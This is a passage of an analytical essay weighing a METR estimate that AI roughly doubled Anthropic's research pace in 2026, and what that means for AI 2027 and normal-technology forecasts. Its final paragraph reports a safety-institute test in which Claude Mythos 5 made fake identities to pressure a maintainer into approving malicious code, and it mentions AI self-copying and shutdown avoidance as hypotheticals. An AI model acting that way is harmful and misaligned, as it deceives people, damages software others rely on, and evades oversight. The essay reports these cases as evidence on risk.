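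| Anthropic staff, April 2026 | 4x | 2x | 1.5x to 1.7x |
| Anthropic staff, November 2026 | 12x | 3.5x | 2.2x to 2.6x |

Only the Anthropic staff's estimates come close to METR's result, though the survey asked about the value of people's work, which isn't quite the same as labour. Greenblatt's figure implies a speed-up of 15–20%, and he had expected 1.15x to 1.3x for 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Either AI became far more useful to Anthropic's researchers within months, or outsiders had been underestimating it, or METR's figure is too high.

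If METR is right, the joint statement in Asterisk was wrong. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as progress at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much to research, where AI is plausibly the cause of the speedup. The company told investors that it might meet this definition imminently, and Cotra thinks the company already has. Because people still run the research, this would be a dramatic acceleration before strong AGI, and neither camp expected one that early.

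### How reliable is the estimate?

Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help its competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way.

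The redactions are most damaging on the question that matters most here, which is whether AI is the cause of Anthropic's pace of progress. The index scores are public, so outsiders can argue about the pace itself. But as Cotra notes, METR's reasons for thinking AI is the cause are redacted, and the 80% figure is a guess that METR called substantially uncertain.

METR disclosed other weaknesses. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. These facts are reasons for care, but they don't suggest that METR invented a result. As Mowshowitz points out, its staff had previously expected less acceleration, so the evidence had to overcome their doubts.

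The public estimate also depends on the method, and other reasonable choices gave 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4, which would put AI's share at only about 1.3x. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two explanations for the difference, which are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, exaggerating the later acceleration, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. The results from public models could also fit a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace, though Mowshowitz considers that explanation untenable once Anthropic's internal models are included.

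People had already offered explanations that didn't involve AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. But the first reasoning models appeared about a year before October 2025, so METR's baseline already includes their initial boost. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suspected that Mythos owed its gains to an unusually large increase in training compute, but METR's finding about compute counts against this. He also thought that AI was probably not helping researchers enough to cause a large acceleration, which METR's 80% estimate contradicts.

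A surprising claim needs especially reliable evidence, because a small chance of error can rival the chance that the claim is true. Suppose the chance that AI would roughly double the pace of progress by late 2026 was 12% under the AI 2027 view and 4% under the normal-technology view. These numbers are invented, and they are low because the result surprised both camps. Suppose also that METR would report a real doubling 80% of the time. The strength of the evidence depends on how often METR would report a doubling by mistake.

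| Chance of a mistaken report | Likelihood ratio for AI 2027 | Credence in AI 2027, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 75% |
| 1% | 2.5 | 72% |
| 5% | 1.75 | 64% |
| 20% | 1.2 | 55% |

METR had unusual access and was reluctant to believe the result, but it relied on its judgement of ambiguous data from one company. A 5% to 20% chance of error seems reasonable, which makes the report worth 0.25 to 0.8 bits of evidence. That is still more than most results that supporters of AI 2027 have cited. This figure could increase if METR found the same thing at OpenAI or Google, or if Anthropic released the redacted evidence.

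### From faster research to superintelligence

Even if AI has doubled the pace of progress, the pace may not keep rising. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation, in which each speedup causes further speedup, leads to superintelligence within a year. Lifland and colleagues cite a simple model by Tom Davidson with a similar result. Davidson's model assumes a software-only singularity, in which AI improves AI software fast enough to keep accelerating its own progress without more chips.

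Much of the disagreement is about that assumption. In one world, each improvement in AI speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it, so the pace goes from 2x to 4x and then 8x. In another, the two effects balance and the pace stays at 2x, so ten years of ordinary progress takes five. Superintelligence might still come sooner in the second world, but there would be no explosion. Both worlds could look identical in November 2026, so METR's estimate hardly favours one over the other. It mainly counts against a third world, in which AI tools barely affect progress.

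The next year or two should show whether bottlenecks limit AI progress or AI 2027's feedback loop accelerates it. Cotra points out that AI's help with research must keep growing just to hold the pace of progress at 2x, because each new improvement takes more work to find. If AI's contribution to research labour went from tenfold to fiftyfold while the pace stayed at 2x, that would be good evidence for bottlenecks. If the pace reached 4x without faster growth in computing power, that would be good evidence for the feedback loop.

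METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't give this finding much weight. METR also reported that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Anthropic researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life" suggesting that this might change soon.

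Bottlenecks inside a lab can be hard to see in output figures. Suppose every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, and coding takes half of researchers' time. By Amdahl's law, making coding instant would let them finish at most twice as many projects, and so write at most twice as much useful code. A commenter made this argument in response to Thomas Kwa, who had used Anthropic's figures on code output to estimate its researchers' speed-up. Others at METR disputed his assumptions. If code output rises far more than twofold, either AI is speeding up the other work too or much of the extra code has little value.

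Narayanan and Kapoor think the main bottlenecks lie outside the lab, and they could answer METR's estimate with arguments they already made in 2025. They think benchmarks measure real ability poorly, and METR's estimate rests on benchmarks made of well-specified tasks. METR itself is unsure how performance on those tasks relates to wider real-world ability. A company could double its rate of progress on such tasks and still have to wait for the real-world experience that Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI requires.

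Given that answer, their claims about diffusion can be tested only with evidence about how people use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in the guide that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

But the answer doesn't justify their statement that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. Thirteen or fourteen months later, METR found that AI was causing most of a large acceleration at one of the leading companies. People still direct the work, so this isn't full self-improvement and only partly meets the condition in their footnote. By their own reasoning, it should still make them somewhat less confident in the whole thesis.

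They also planned to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into a warning system that shows when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that reaching such thresholds would test their claims about non-technical barriers much more severely. If agents passed the threshold for legal work, little change at law firms over the next five years would be strong evidence for the normal-technology view, and rapid change would be strong evidence against it.

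METR's estimate bears much less on whether AI will cause a catastrophe. In the adversarial collaboration, both groups put the chance of very capable AI by 2100 at about 90%, yet their estimates of the risk differed by a factor of more than 160. Earlier arrival would leave less time to prepare, and evidence for it might weaken the sceptics' assumption that the world usually changes slowly, but that evidence wouldn't directly show what goals the AI will have. METR also separated the two questions in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It thought that Anthropic's mid-July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

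The sceptics said demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their estimates more, and a few have begun to appear. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Bot Mutiny, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute has found no evidence of harm outside the test. This behaviour is still far less dangerous than an AI that can copy itself and avoid being shut down. If a sceptic who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.12% thought such behaviour three times as likely in a world where the catastrophe will happen as in one where it won't, their estimate should rise to about 0.36%.
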